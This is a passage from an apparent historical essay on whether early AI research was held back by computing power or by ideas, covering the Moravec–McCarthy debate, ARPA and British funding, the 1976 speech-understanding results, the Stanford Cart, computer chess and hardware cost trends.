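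He would have done better to drop the word "known" and rely on his argument that faster computers let people compare schemes by experiment. That argument depends only on the weaker claim that someone with enough computing power could find the right operations by trying many. Neither he nor McCarthy had evidence of how many attempts it would take.

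## How funding and publication affected the hardware question

McCarthy debated hardware with Moravec, but Moravec thought most of their colleagues preferred to avoid the subject. At the end of his 1976 essay, he asked why so few people shared his view if the shortage of computing power was as obvious as he claimed. He recalled that many early AI researchers had suspected their machines were much too small, but had hoped clever mathematics and better technology would soon make up the difference. Computers then improved tenfold every five years, but the results were still "embarrassingly sparse".

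He gave four reasons why researchers had not concluded that they needed far more computing power. They were indulging in wishful thinking, they felt that they could do nothing about the shortage, and they feared that funders would cut their money if AI looked impractical. The scientific snobbery of the field's leaders also made them prefer theory to engineering.

These were a doctoral student's guesses about the motives of senior people who disagreed with him, and he gave no evidence for them. He also assumed that the shortage was obvious. Anyone who believed, as McCarthy did, that existing machines were fast enough had no shortage to hide. Moravec also does not seem to have suffered for speaking up. He listed McCarthy among those who had helped or encouraged him with the essay, and Carnegie Mellon hired him after he finished his doctorate in 1980.

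Wishful thinking is the hardest of the four to test, because it is hard to distinguish from honest optimism from the outside. McCarthy mentioned in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs were still no better than experienced amateurs in 1978, and he did lose it. The bet suggests that he meant what he said, but he may still have believed it partly because it was convenient.

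The feeling of helplessness is easier to check, and the evidence for it is mixed. Laboratories ordered faster processors when they could, and MIT designed a computer. McCarthy pointed out that the first proposals for time-sharing came partly from people who wanted it for AI. But these efforts gave each researcher only a few times more computing power, and nobody could buy a millionfold increase. Moravec calculated that a million dollars would pay for a thousand small computers, each somewhat less powerful than a KA-10. By his estimate, together they would provide about a thousandth of the computing power that human-level intelligence required.

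### What ARPA paid for

Fear of losing money would have mattered most at the large American laboratories, which depended heavily on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), known as DARPA from 1972. Lighthill had noticed something similar in 1972, when he wrote in his contribution to the volume by Lighthill and colleagues that scientists who depend on money from military or other mission-oriented agencies commonly "close their ranks" and avoid public disagreement, hoping to increase the total available. This independently supports Moravec's suspicion, but only weakly, because Lighthill was an outsider writing about scientists in general and did not mention hardware.

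When they asked ARPA for money in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970), the heads of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that AI faced a "serious crisis of identity". They said that programs hardly approached a small child's competence in understanding space, time or people's desires. They called the large amount of work on perceptrons (simple networks that learn by adjusting weights) a serious deflection of effort, and suspected that theorem proving was becoming another.

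The MIT researchers were willing to give bad news to their sponsor, ARPA, but in this case they could also offer a remedy. They proposed to find out how to organise everyday knowledge, and guessed that a powerful intelligence would need fewer than a million statements of it. A researcher who told ARPA that its computers were a million times too slow would have had much less work to propose for the following year. This is a plausible reason for keeping quiet about hardware, but it is inferred from the incentives, and no one at MIT is on record as admitting it.

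Minsky and Papert expected their work to be limited by mechanical hands, and they did not ask for a faster computer. They wrote that within two or three years ARPA's projects would need hands with good tactile sensors and better control of force. They were presenting a research plan, not a budget, so it shows what they regarded as scientific obstacles but not everything MIT bought.

The amount of computing required nevertheless influenced what they built. Their new programming language, PLANNER, was supposed to include "demons", procedures that run when a certain kind of event occurs. In a chess program, for example, a demon could detect any proposed king move and check whether castling still mattered. Checking constantly for such events took so much computing that MIT's programmers used a smaller version of the language, in which demons could recognise only simple patterns.

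A vision program by A. K. Griffith saved computation in a similar way. It first ran a quick search for the edges of objects, which often missed real lines but seldom reported false ones. It then checked whether the lines formed reasonable shapes, and ran slower, more sensitive tests only where a line seemed to be missing. Minsky and Papert praised this method because it was much more reliable for the same amount of computation.

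With a much faster computer, Griffith could have run the slow tests over the whole picture. He would still have needed a way to reject false lines, so his method did more than save time. But it fits Moravec's complaint that researchers spent their effort on reducing computation. MIT treated the limits of its computers as a reason to organise programs better, and did not present them to ARPA as a problem to solve.

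The proposal also shows how laboratory leaders could influence a field directly. Minsky and Papert wrote that dozens or perhaps hundreds of people were working on methods of deduction while almost everyone shunned the problem of knowledge, so they were not encouraging their students to work on more efficient theorem provers. In 1970 they still saw themselves as a minority correcting a trend, which makes it less likely that they favoured knowledge because it was the safe choice.

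In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, again pressed the laboratories for results the armed forces could use.

The amendment had not driven MIT away from basic research by December 1970. Minsky and Papert were planning to devote much of their effort to simplified models of everyday situations, and their student Eugene Charniak was studying how a program could understand stories for young children. In one story, Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him a lollipop for it. A program needs information about bargaining to work out why she criticizes the ball.

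Pressure for applications could also either reduce or increase researchers' need for faster hardware. A project leader who had to show results within two years might choose a narrow expert system that ran on the laboratory's existing computer, but one who had to build a self-steering vehicle would soon find that computer much too slow. The amendment and Heilmeier's demands may have made researchers more cautious about what they promised, but they don't explain why the field as a whole discounted speed.

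### Edinburgh, Lighthill and the Alvey Programme

In Britain, AI researchers quarrelled partly over computers before the government's research council withdrew its confidence in the field. Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception opened in 1966 with a large grant from the Science Research Council. Donald Michie wanted to discover how to design intelligent robots, while his colleagues Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory wanted to use computers to model human thought. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), competition for computer equipment worsened relations until the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a separate department.

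Edinburgh also pressed for a DEC-10, the later name for the PDP-10. Michie called it embarrassing that British researchers had to import an American machine to compete. He proposed that Britain develop AI software for its own computers, in a project that could reach full speed by about 1977. He noted that the Americans were working on at least twenty times the British scale. In his reply to Lighthill, he made clear that he mainly wanted the Americans' software rather than much greater computing power.

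The council had several reasons to doubt the field before Lighthill wrote anything. The Royal Society account mentions the council's concern that British AI was not delivering the promised results. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), Jim Howe blamed the feud among the senior staff, which the council had learned about. Howe was one of those staff and later led the department, so he knew the dispute at first hand but was not detached from it.

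Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, examined Lighthill's papers and concluded that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. His technical argument about combinatorial explosion was therefore only one of the things that counted against the field, although a panel of the council's own Computing Science Committee had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence.

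The consequences for Edinburgh were serious. In 1974 the university replaced its several AI departments with a single one and gave Michie a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that the new department had only four academic staff by 1979. Lighthill told the council's chairman in 1982 that the changes following his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. The department did produce distinguished work in those years, though with very few staff.

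The department's research shifted towards automated reasoning, models of human thinking and children's learning. These subjects generally need less equipment than robots do, so a shortage of money may have pushed it towards them. But the reorganisation had also separated the department from Michie, who had led the robot work, and that could explain much of the change.

Edinburgh's researchers got to use the computer they wanted. By 1977, David Warren and his colleagues had written a compiler for the DEC-10 that made Prolog, a logic programming language, practical for general use. They could not have done this if the loss of confidence in AI had kept them from having better hardware.

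Funding for AI returned in the 1980s under the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", the subject of a meeting held in September 1982 by the council, by now the Science and Engineering Research Council. The council accepted the meeting's findings, which became part of the Alvey Programme, the government's scheme for advanced information technology. Williams and colleagues describe Alvey as Britain's response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, while Howe credited the practical success of expert systems with ending the damage that Lighthill had done. Both probably helped, because Japan's project gave the government a reason to act quickly and expert systems already worked.

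Another review in October 1982 recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Roger Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill nine years earlier, co-wrote it. Under Alvey the department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. In 1983 it started a master's degree in knowledge-based systems that went on to produce 40 to 50 graduates a year.

British researchers in 1983 therefore had a strong reason to describe their work as knowledge-based, and many students learned the subject under that name. It is harder to tell how far this changed anyone's opinion of computing power. The name may have favoured one approach, but Alvey also funded robotics and machine vision at Edinburgh, and a five-year project to demonstrate real-time recognition of continuous speech. Some of the work it funded needed fast computers.

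### Programmes that did pay for hardware

By the early 1980s, AI laboratories and companies were spending heavily on Lisp machines, the single-user computers that MIT had designed in the 1970s. The machines were meant to give each researcher a separate processor and good programming tools, not to approach the power of a brain, so buying them was consistent with discounting raw computing power.

Buying a Lisp machine was consistent with believing that ideas were the main obstacle, since the machine helped people try their ideas sooner. The review *ARPA and SCI* describes a later user of a Lisp machine's operating system who came to admire the programming tools more and the AI programs of the period less.

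Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, was more ambitious. It set out to build highly parallel computers for logical inference, using ideas from Prolog. Its planners had accepted the symbolic approach and wanted much more computing power so that machines could draw conclusions from explicit statements faster.

DARPA used the Japanese project to persuade Congress to pay for Strategic Computing. The programme's 1983 plan described existing machines as far too slow for real-time vision. *ARPA and SCI* contains long extracts from a history of the programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman (2002). Steven Squires, one of the programme's managers, sought orders of magnitude more computing power by connecting processors in parallel. The programme supported Hillis's Connection Machine and several rival designs. It also supported a service that let researchers and students send in a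 chip design and get a working chip back within two months for a few hundred dollars.

In 1983, an agency that admitted how slow its computers were received more money, which fits poorly with Moravec's theory about funding. But the agency had advantages that a laboratory in 1976 lacked: a foreign rival that worried Congress, chips that were cheaper to design, and a list of military uses. The programme shows that a field can admit a shortage of computing power without losing support, but not what would have happened if Stanford had told ARPA the same thing seven years earlier.

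Strategic Computing also set targets for expert systems, which show what its planners thought speed was for:

| | Existing systems | Strategic Computing's target |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Rules applied per second | 50 to 100 | 12,000 |

The planners wanted 15 times as many rules, running 120 to 240 times as fast. They said a shortage of computing power had been holding back AI, especially expert systems. That contradicts the claim that more computing power would be futile, at least for large systems that had to keep up with events. But they wanted hundreds of times more speed, not a million times more, and they expected it to be useful because the programs would contain more knowledge.

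Faster processors did not make expert-system rules easier to write. Roland and Shiman reported that MYCIN had taken twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA hired two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop expert-system software that could serve many applications, but by 1987 it was preparing to end their contracts. Roland and Shiman concluded that AI had been unable to exploit the powerful machines that DARPA's programme produced.

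The hardware arrived but the general expert system did not, which supports the people who had put knowledge first. It is weaker evidence against Moravec's proposal, because hand-written rules make poor use of a large increase in speed. The AI work did produce DART, a planning system that the armed forces used to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. DART reportedly saved more than the whole programme had cost.

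When the programme disappointed them, its managers gave up the goal of machine intelligence but kept pursuing faster computers. They renamed the effort "high performance computing" and turned to other large scientific problems. DARPA's interest in hardware outlasted its hopes for AI, so it is hard to blame American funders for any general prejudice against computing power.

### What AI researchers published

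The field's main outlets were the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which met every two years from 1969, the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which began in 1970, and the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which began in 1980. Finding out whether they discriminated against arguments about hardware would require counting the papers submitted on each subject as well as those published, because a shortage of published papers on hardware could mean either that editors rejected such papers or that few people wrote them.

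In his 1974 review in *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy complained that much of the field had the "look ma, no hands" disease. He said researchers would get a computer to do something no computer had done before and publish a paper announcing it, often without a coherent account of how the program worked. His example was a newsletter that printed the games from a computer chess tournament as though the programs were human players and nobody could look inside them. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, and how a later program might recognise the same kind of position.

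This counts partly against Moravec's charge of snobbery. If people could publish a paper simply by getting a program to work, the field did not reward only theory. But this way of publishing may still have discouraged work on computing power. A researcher who wanted to be first to do something had good reason to choose a task that his existing computer could handle, because he would have nothing to announce if his program needed a machine a thousand times faster.

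McCarthy's remedy would not have helped Moravec much either. He wanted papers to identify the intellectual mechanisms that a task requires, and a program that succeeded through speed alone might have given its author few to describe. He also complained of a second disease, working only on theories that people could already express mathematically. He cited control theory and statistical decision theory as attractive mathematics that had turned out to have little relevance to AI. So there was some truth in Moravec's charge, but McCarthy, the most prominent theorist at Moravec's own laboratory, shared part of his complaint.

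There is better evidence that leading researchers wanted a theory above all. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) defined the scientific goal of AI as a systematic theory of intelligent processes, wherever they may be found. In his reply to Lighthill, he compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test ideas about aerodynamics. He wrote that the corresponding science of intelligence was still primitive. Moravec drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of flight, that powerful engines came first and aerodynamics second.

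Michie also said that funders should judge AI researchers by whether they advanced the state of programming and introduced more expressive computer languages. By that standard, a new language counted as progress even if the programs written in it did little, but running a familiar program on a much faster computer did not. This was advice to a research council, not an editor's policy, but it came from the founder of Britain's oldest AI group.

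Theorists of this kind saw value in experiments. Michie's group built a robot that could assemble a toy from a heap of parts, and he wanted better equipment for it. He and Moravec disagreed about the purpose of experiments. A small, slow demonstration may be enough to test a principle, but not to find a method by trial and error.

Moravec's argument first circulated as an essay at Stanford's AI laboratory, and the popular version appeared in 1979 in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine. Laboratory papers were an ordinary way to publish in AI. Minsky's paper on frames, one of the most influential of the decade, also first appeared as one. Moravec may have preferred a magazine because it could reach far more readers than a conference. These venues therefore don't show that the field's journals would have refused his argument.

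The conferences did accept work that depended on better hardware. AAAI's first conference, in 1980, included Fahlman's design for a million-element parallel computer, with a specific scheme for searching a store of knowledge. The following year, IJCAI published Moravec's paper on his cart, a robot that had crossed a room. By contrast, Moravec's 1976 essay contained an estimate, a sketch of a parallel computer and an appeal to the profession to demand more power. Few editors of technical journals in any science would have known how to handle such an essay, whatever they thought about hardware.

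## Early tests of speed against knowledge in speech, vision and chess

Moravec and McCarthy argued about computing power mainly with estimates and analogies. Experiments could have settled one of their disagreements, whether more computation would have improved the programs of the day, by giving a program ten or a hundred times as much computing and seeing whether it did better. Few people tried this deliberately. The closest thing in the 1970s was a speech project in which several groups built rival programs to meet the same targets and counted the instructions each one used.

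### The speech project's targets

In 1971 a study group led by Newell recommended a five-year attempt to build programs that understood connected speech, in which people run their words together. ARPA funded the attempt. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues list the targets in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980). The programs had to accept many speakers and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but they could assume a quiet room, a good microphone, "a highly artificial syntax" and a narrow subject. They had to misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences and finish within a few times the length of the recording on a 100-MIPS computer.

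In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977), Reddy put this allowance at about 300 million instructions per second of speech. A KL-10, at 1.8 MIPS, would take almost three minutes to execute them. The study group had therefore set its targets for a computer more than fifty times as fast as those Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon mostly used. The study group had planned for the shortage of computing power, although Moravec complained that his colleagues had glossed over it.

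Understanding speech requires a search because many sounds are ambiguous. Erman and colleagues give the example of a listener who is unsure whether a speaker said "till" or "tell" before the name Bob, and whether "rings" or "brings" came after it, which makes four possible phrases. A sentence with ten such words has 1,024 possible readings, and most ambiguous words have more than two candidates.

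### Hearsay-I and Dragon

Reddy's group built several systems that it expected to throw away. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, and always extended the most promising interpretation first. When someone dictated a chess move, the meaning module checked the board and rejected interpretations that made no sense in that position. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, put all its knowledge into one network of possible sounds and searched every path through it.

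Over a wide range of tasks, Hearsay-I got 69 percent of sentences wrong and used 3 to 15 million instructions per second of speech. Dragon got 51 percent wrong and used 14 to 50 million. Dragon searched more and made fewer mistakes, as Moravec would have expected, but the two programs also represented their knowledge differently, so the extra search may not fully explain the result. On spoken chess, for which its designers had trained it carefully, Hearsay-I got only 21 percent of sentences wrong and used just 2 million instructions. Reddy later thought that Hearsay-I's design could have met ARPA's targets with what his group had since learned about speech sounds.

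### How Hearsay-II worked

Hearsay-II was the group's largest effort. It consisted of separate programs called knowledge sources, each dealing with one aspect of speech. They communicated by reading and writing hypotheses on a shared data structure called the blackboard. Erman and colleagues followed the system through a question to a database of AI papers, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say:

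1. One knowledge source cut the recording into short segments and compared each segment with 98 speech sounds.
2. Another grouped the segments into likely types of syllable.
3. A third looked up words containing those syllables. This typically left about 50 of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary as candidates at each syllable.
4. A fourth joined neighbouring candidates into short sequences, using a rough version of the grammar that took less than 1 percent as much processing time as the full one.
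5. Others checked the best sequences against the full grammar, predicted which words could come before or after them, and compared each prediction with the recording.
6. When no competing phrase was worth extending, the system accepted the best complete sentence and turned it into a database query.

In the later steps, a scheduler chose which knowledge source to run next, giving priority to whichever seemed likely to extend the most credible hypotheses. It had to work from unreliable word hypotheses. The third step found only about 75 percent of the words actually spoken, and a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average among some 20 competitors. Before reaching the right answer, the system also built incorrect phrases beginning "Are Reddy and".

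In one experiment, the group replaced the scheduler with a rule that ran every applicable knowledge source in turn. The error rate rose from 29 to 48 percent, and processing took more than twice as long. This is good evidence for the mainstream view, because the version that did more computing also made more mistakes.

### How Harpy worked

*The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Bruce Lowerre's thesis, describes how he compared the design choices in Hearsay-I and Dragon and used the results to design Harpy, which had no scheduler or blackboard.

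Much of Harpy's work happened before anyone spoke, when a compiler turned its grammar into a network. Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a language of six sentences. Two are "Please help me" and "Please help us", and the other four are "Please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". In the network, all six start with the same "please" and then branch to "help" or "show". The compiler replaced each word with a smaller network of its pronunciations and applied rules for how the end of one word affects the start of the next. Every path through the finished network was then a way of saying a permitted sentence. The network for the full 1,011-word language had 15,000 nodes, each standing for one speech sound, and took 13 hours to compile on a KL-10.

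To recognise a sentence, Harpy went through the recording one segment at a time, keeping a set of partial paths, each scored by how well its sounds had matched so far. For each new segment, it extended these paths to every node that could come next. If two paths reached the same node, it kept only the better one. It then dropped every path whose score was too far behind the best. If the speaker clearly said "show", the paths through "help" were soon dropped, but if the sound was unclear, paths through both words survived until later sounds separated their scores. This method, called beam search, typically examined only about 3 percent of the network.

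Harpy avoided the combinatorial explosion by keeping one path per node. If 33 words can follow at each point, there are about 43 billion possible seven-word sentences, but Harpy never had to keep more than 15,000 paths. Even a complete search, like Dragon's, takes time roughly in proportion to the size of the network, so a computer ten times as fast could search a network about ten times as large. But the network grows quickly as the language becomes less restricted. Erman and colleagues considered this one of Harpy's two main limitations. The other was that every new kind of knowledge had to fit into the network.

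### The results of 1976

Groups outside Carnegie Mellon also built systems. Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts, made one called HWIM, for "Hear What I Mean", and the System Development Corporation (SDC) in California made another. Erman and colleagues reproduce the final comparison:

| | Average number of possible next words | Sentences tested | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
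|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | | | under 10% | about 300 |
| Harpy | 33 | 184 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 33 or 46 | 22 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| SDC | 105 | 54 | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM | 196 | 124 | 56% | 500 |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets, and it used less than a tenth of the computing that the study group had allowed. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary report, credits it with 91 percent sentence accuracy for five speakers.

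HWIM used nearly 18 times as many instructions as Harpy and did far worse, but the comparison is unfair because HWIM's language allowed about six times as many words at each point. Harpy and Hearsay-II are easier to compare because they used the same vocabulary and, in one version, the same grammar. But Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate comes from only 22 sentences, two of which it misunderstood. Reddy reported a 16 percent error rate for Hearsay-II on about 100 other sentences with the simple grammar, which makes Harpy's lead more convincing.

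The speech tests were far from ordinary conversation. Harpy's users asked for documents in a fixed set of sentence patterns, wore a headset microphone, and first recorded about 20 training sentences each. The table also gives only one level of computing power for each system, so it does not show how much better Harpy would have done on a faster machine with a wider beam.

### Two ways to read Harpy's success

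Erman and colleagues, who had built the losing system, Hearsay-II, suggested three reasons for Harpy's greater accuracy. Harpy was efficient enough to search a relatively large part of the possibilities, so it could keep a path despite several badly matched sounds, while Hearsay-II had to discard hypotheses earlier and was more likely to discard the right one. Harpy also had better rules for how neighbouring words run together, although Hearsay-II could have used the same rules. Finally, Harpy's designers had tested and tuned it much more, partly because each test took less computing.

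Moravec had predicted that faster computers would help researchers by letting them compare more schemes. Harpy's development supports him, because the program's efficiency gave its designers the same advantage. Each test took little computing, so they could try many designs. They needed to do so because nobody could work out the best design in advance. Reddy listed 10 to 15 design decisions with 3 to 10 options each, estimated that they allowed between a million and a hundred million different systems, and blamed the field's slow progress on this number.

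Harpy won while using a third as many instructions as Hearsay-II. It could search with so little computing only because its network already contained the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for joining words, most of which people had supplied. Reddy concluded that speech was one of the few areas of AI in which adding knowledge had made programs both faster and more accurate.

Harpy therefore fits neither of Minsky and Papert's strategies well. Its search was uniform, like a power strategy, but it searched only particular knowledge about one small language. Preparing that knowledge took thirteen hours on a KL-10, or about 84 billion instructions, as many as Harpy needed to recognise 50 minutes of speech.

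The results support the sufficiency claim for this one narrow task. Reddy's group ran Harpy's method on a PDP-11/40E minicomputer by keeping most of the network outside main memory, and it was about as fast and accurate as on a KA-10. Another version ran several tasks faster than real time on C.mmp, an experimental computer with many processors. Memory was a tighter limit. Reddy reported that Harpy used 256K words of memory, all that a PDP-10 program could address, and he expected vocabularies of more than 10,000 words to need a different way of storing the network. Erman and colleagues noted that falling prices would also make larger networks feasible.

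Hearsay-II's history is better evidence for putting ideas ahead of computing speed. Its first complete version, in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of 250 words. By the end of the year, a redesigned version got 19 percent wrong with 1,011 words on the same type of computer. A faster machine probably would not have fixed the January version, although it might have helped the group find the better design sooner.

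Other AI researchers took up Hearsay-II's design more readily than Harpy's. Topics in *Speech Understanding and AI/AI and Speech Understanding* (Walker, Erman and colleagues, 1977), a panel discussion at IJCAI, included how to organise research on complex systems with many sources of knowledge. By 1980 researchers had adapted Hearsay-II's blackboard to protein crystals, pictures and planning. This was a reasonable choice for problems that nobody could yet express as one network. But Erman and colleagues admitted that a broad search of compiled knowledge becomes more attractive as people understand a problem better.

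Newell wrote a long analysis of Harpy as a possible model of how people understand speech. Erman and colleagues quote his opinion that almost all the basic methods of intelligent systems are "some variation of search, responsive to the particular knowledge available". On that view, a program's performance depends on both how much it can search and what it knows, and Harpy's designers had improved the two together.

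### The Stanford Cart

Steven Rubin applied Harpy's structure to interpreting pictures, but the vision program most relevant to the dispute was Moravec's own, which drove the Stanford Cart. At each stop, the cart's camera slid along a short track and took nine pictures. The program picked out distinctive points in one picture, found them again in the others, and used how far each point had shifted between pictures to calculate its distance. It compared these distances with those from the previous stop to estimate how the cart had moved. It then planned a path around the obstacles and drove the cart a short way along it.

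Each of these moves took between 1 and 1.6 billion instructions. On a computer a thousand times as fast as the KL-10, the same program would have finished one of its five-hour, 20-metre courses in 18 seconds, a little over a metre per second, if the camera and motors could have kept up. The method worked on several indoor courses, so the slow computer kept the cart from moving at walking pace. This is the clearest case of a program that would have become much more useful on a faster machine, and the thousandfold increase it needed was only a thousandth of the increase Moravec was asking for.

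Slow computing explains only some of the cart's mistakes. One of the two major reasons Moravec gave for its poorer performance outdoors was harsh lighting, which put very bright surfaces next to very dark shadows and produced poor pictures. A faster computer would not have improved the pictures. Nor would it have helped with a plain white wall, which has none of the distinctive points the method depended on.

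Moravec's other reason was that the computing was so slow that outdoor shadows moved between the cart's stops. A single move could take 15 minutes, and the sun moves almost four degrees across the sky in that time. A program that treats the edge of a shadow as a fixed point will therefore misjudge how far the cart has moved. A faster computer would have reduced this problem without any new ideas.

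The delay also made it harder for Moravec to improve the method. With five-hour runs, he could test a change on a full course at most four times a day, even with the computer to himself. Lowerre could test Harpy on a three-second sentence in under a minute of computing. This gap in testing speed may have mattered as much as any difference in difficulty between speech and vision, though nobody can separate the two effects on this evidence.

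### Chess

Chess provided the clearest evidence, because simple search programs kept improving as computers became faster. In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy had predicted that better tree search would not be enough for master-level play. A program would also have to work out, for example, how a passed pawn and a rook on the seventh rank help each other, and apply the answer to real positions. But in 1983 Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories to search about 160,000 positions a second, became the first computer to earn the title of master in the United States. In 1988 Deep Thought, which graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built to search about 700,000 positions a second, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen and shared first place in a strong tournament. Hans Berliner had used an endgame in his 1974 dissertation to show that programs needed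 a global strategy, because a program that searched only five half-moves ahead would choose the wrong king move. In 1989 several leading programs found the right move by brute force within 20 seconds.

Most AI researchers lost interest in chess as fast search took over, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Their usual reply was that chess is a special case. It has exact rules, a few dozen legal moves and a clear result, so a program can test a plan without knowing anything about the world. This is a good reason to doubt that brute force would work on conversation or medical diagnosis. But McCarthy had defended chess in 1974 as a way to test representations and methods of problem solving, and he had made a definite prediction about it that proved wrong. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed forty years of progress in computer chess not only to a ten-million-fold increase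 in the number of move sequences that machines could explore, but also to a handful of good ideas and stored openings and endings.

### What an observer could have inferred in 1980 and 1988

In 1980 a fair observer could have rejected the futility claim as a general rule. The cart would clearly have benefited from a faster computer, and a faster computer had already helped Northwestern University's program win a chess tournament against human players. In speech recognition, Dragon's complete search had beaten Hearsay-I's narrower one. But the observer would also have had good reasons to accept the priority claim for most research. Reddy's group had met a difficult target with a tenth of the planned computing, and had cut Hearsay-II's errors within a year without a new kind of machine. The evidence suggested that laboratories should buy enough computing power to make experiments quick, but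 it did not favour buying power in place of ideas.

It was still an open question whether existing computers were powerful enough. Harpy showed that a PDP-10 could handle a thousand words and a fixed grammar, but no comparable system existed for ordinary conversation or for recognising objects in a room. Moravec's factor of a million was also untested, since neither Harpy nor the cart had needed anywhere near that much computing power.

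By 1988 the case for speed was stronger. Chess programs that relied on fast search had reached master level, contrary to what one of the field's founders had expected. In speech, Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx system at Carnegie Mellon recognised about a thousand words spoken by people whose voices were not in its training recordings. It combined a probabilistic network like Dragon's with Harpy's beam search, and estimated the probabilities from thousands of recorded sentences. More computing and more recordings could therefore improve its performance without specialists having to supply more rules.

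The results in vision were more mixed. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove a van at 96 kilometres an hour along an empty stretch of autobahn. Its small set of microprocessors examined only the parts of each picture where the edges of the lane were likely to be. Knowing where to look saved so much computation that the van did not need a supercomputer. Moravec could fairly reply that following an empty road is much easier than seeing as well as a person does.

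An observer in 1988 could therefore have expected faster computers to help wherever someone had a method that improved with more computing, such as broad search or training on recorded examples. DARPA's managers were finding out that hand-written expert systems did not improve this way. Nobody yet knew how many of the tasks that people do easily, such as seeing and talking, could be done by methods that did.

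## Could faster machines have been foreseen, bought and used?

A researcher in the 1970s who agreed with Moravec that faster computers would help still had to ask when they would arrive, who would pay for them, and what to run on them.

### What the trends showed

The best-known forecast came from Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) reported that components were cheapest on a chip that held about 50 of them, and that this number was doubling every year. He expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

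In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) confirmed that the complexity of chips had roughly doubled every year, growing 65,000-fold since 1959. He attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips, a factor of 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer designs that wasted less space. There was little space left to save, so he expected complexity to double only every two years by the end of the decade.

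Moravec looked at the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 in 1951 to $1 in 1960, and to a twentieth of a cent in a $5 calculator by 1976. That 200,000-fold fall in 25 years is slightly faster than his rule of a factor of ten every five years.

| Trend | Time for a millionfold gain | Date reached from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year (Moore, 1965) | 20 years | 1996 |
| Ten times every five years (Moravec) | 30 years | 2006 |
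| Doubling every two years (Moore, 1975) | 40 years | 2016 |

The dates are rough because Moore counted components and Moravec priced transistors, and neither directly measures a computer's speed. Moravec's later data on whole computers fit the slowest trend best. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) found that the computing power $1,000 could buy grew a millionfold between 1940 and 1980.

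In 1976, however, he thought AI could have its millionfold gain in ten years. A million dollars spent on a thousand small computers instead of one large one would immediately buy almost a thousand times the power of a PDP-10. The usual trend would multiply this by 100 over ten years. He expected another factor of ten because manufacturers were about to put processors into washing machines, televisions and cars, and prices had fallen unusually fast when transistor radios and calculators reached a mass market.

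The small computers also had to work together, so Moravec proposed a network that would sort messages by the address of the receiving processor, using a design K. E. Batcher had published in 1968. If two messages had the same destination, the more urgent one would get through and the sender of the other would be told it had failed. For 1,024 processors, the network would need about four chips per processor and would deliver a message in one or two microseconds. Moravec also sketched a version of Lisp that would send each part of a calculation to a different processor, but he admitted that his ideas about software were "only partly baked".

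Prices fell more slowly than Moravec had hoped. The economist William Nordhaus later estimated, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, that the cost of computing after inflation fell by a factor of about 38 from 1965 to 1975, but only about 9 from 1975 to 1985. Moravec had predicted a factor of 1,000 for almost the same decade. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. In the decade after 1985, the cost fell by a factor of about 1,700.

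Moravec kept pushing back his prediction of when a computer would match the brain's power. He recalled that by the end of the 1970s he expected such a machine in about 20 years, and only if AI received as much effort as nuclear weapons. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer of that power in 2020 or 2030. He remembered his original plan as costing a few billion dollars, although he had suggested in his 1976 essay that a million dollars would buy enough processors by 1986.

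Someone who rejected the ten-year plan could still have accepted the slower trend of a tenfold gain every five years. That meant only a fourfold gain over a three-year grant, too little to change what most programs could do, but a thousandfold gain in 15 years, well within a career. The full millionfold gain would have taken 30 years, by which time a student aged 25 in 1976 would have been 55.

This is a good argument for the priority claim. Buyers of radios and calculators were already paying for better chips, and AI laboratories could do little to speed up that progress. Waiting could even be the quickest way to finish a large computation. A job that would take 50 years on a PDP-10 would take about two years on a machine of the same price seven years later, or about nine years in total with the wait. But the trend was also a reason to start developing methods for much faster machines, which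 a laboratory could do without buying one.

### Why AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS

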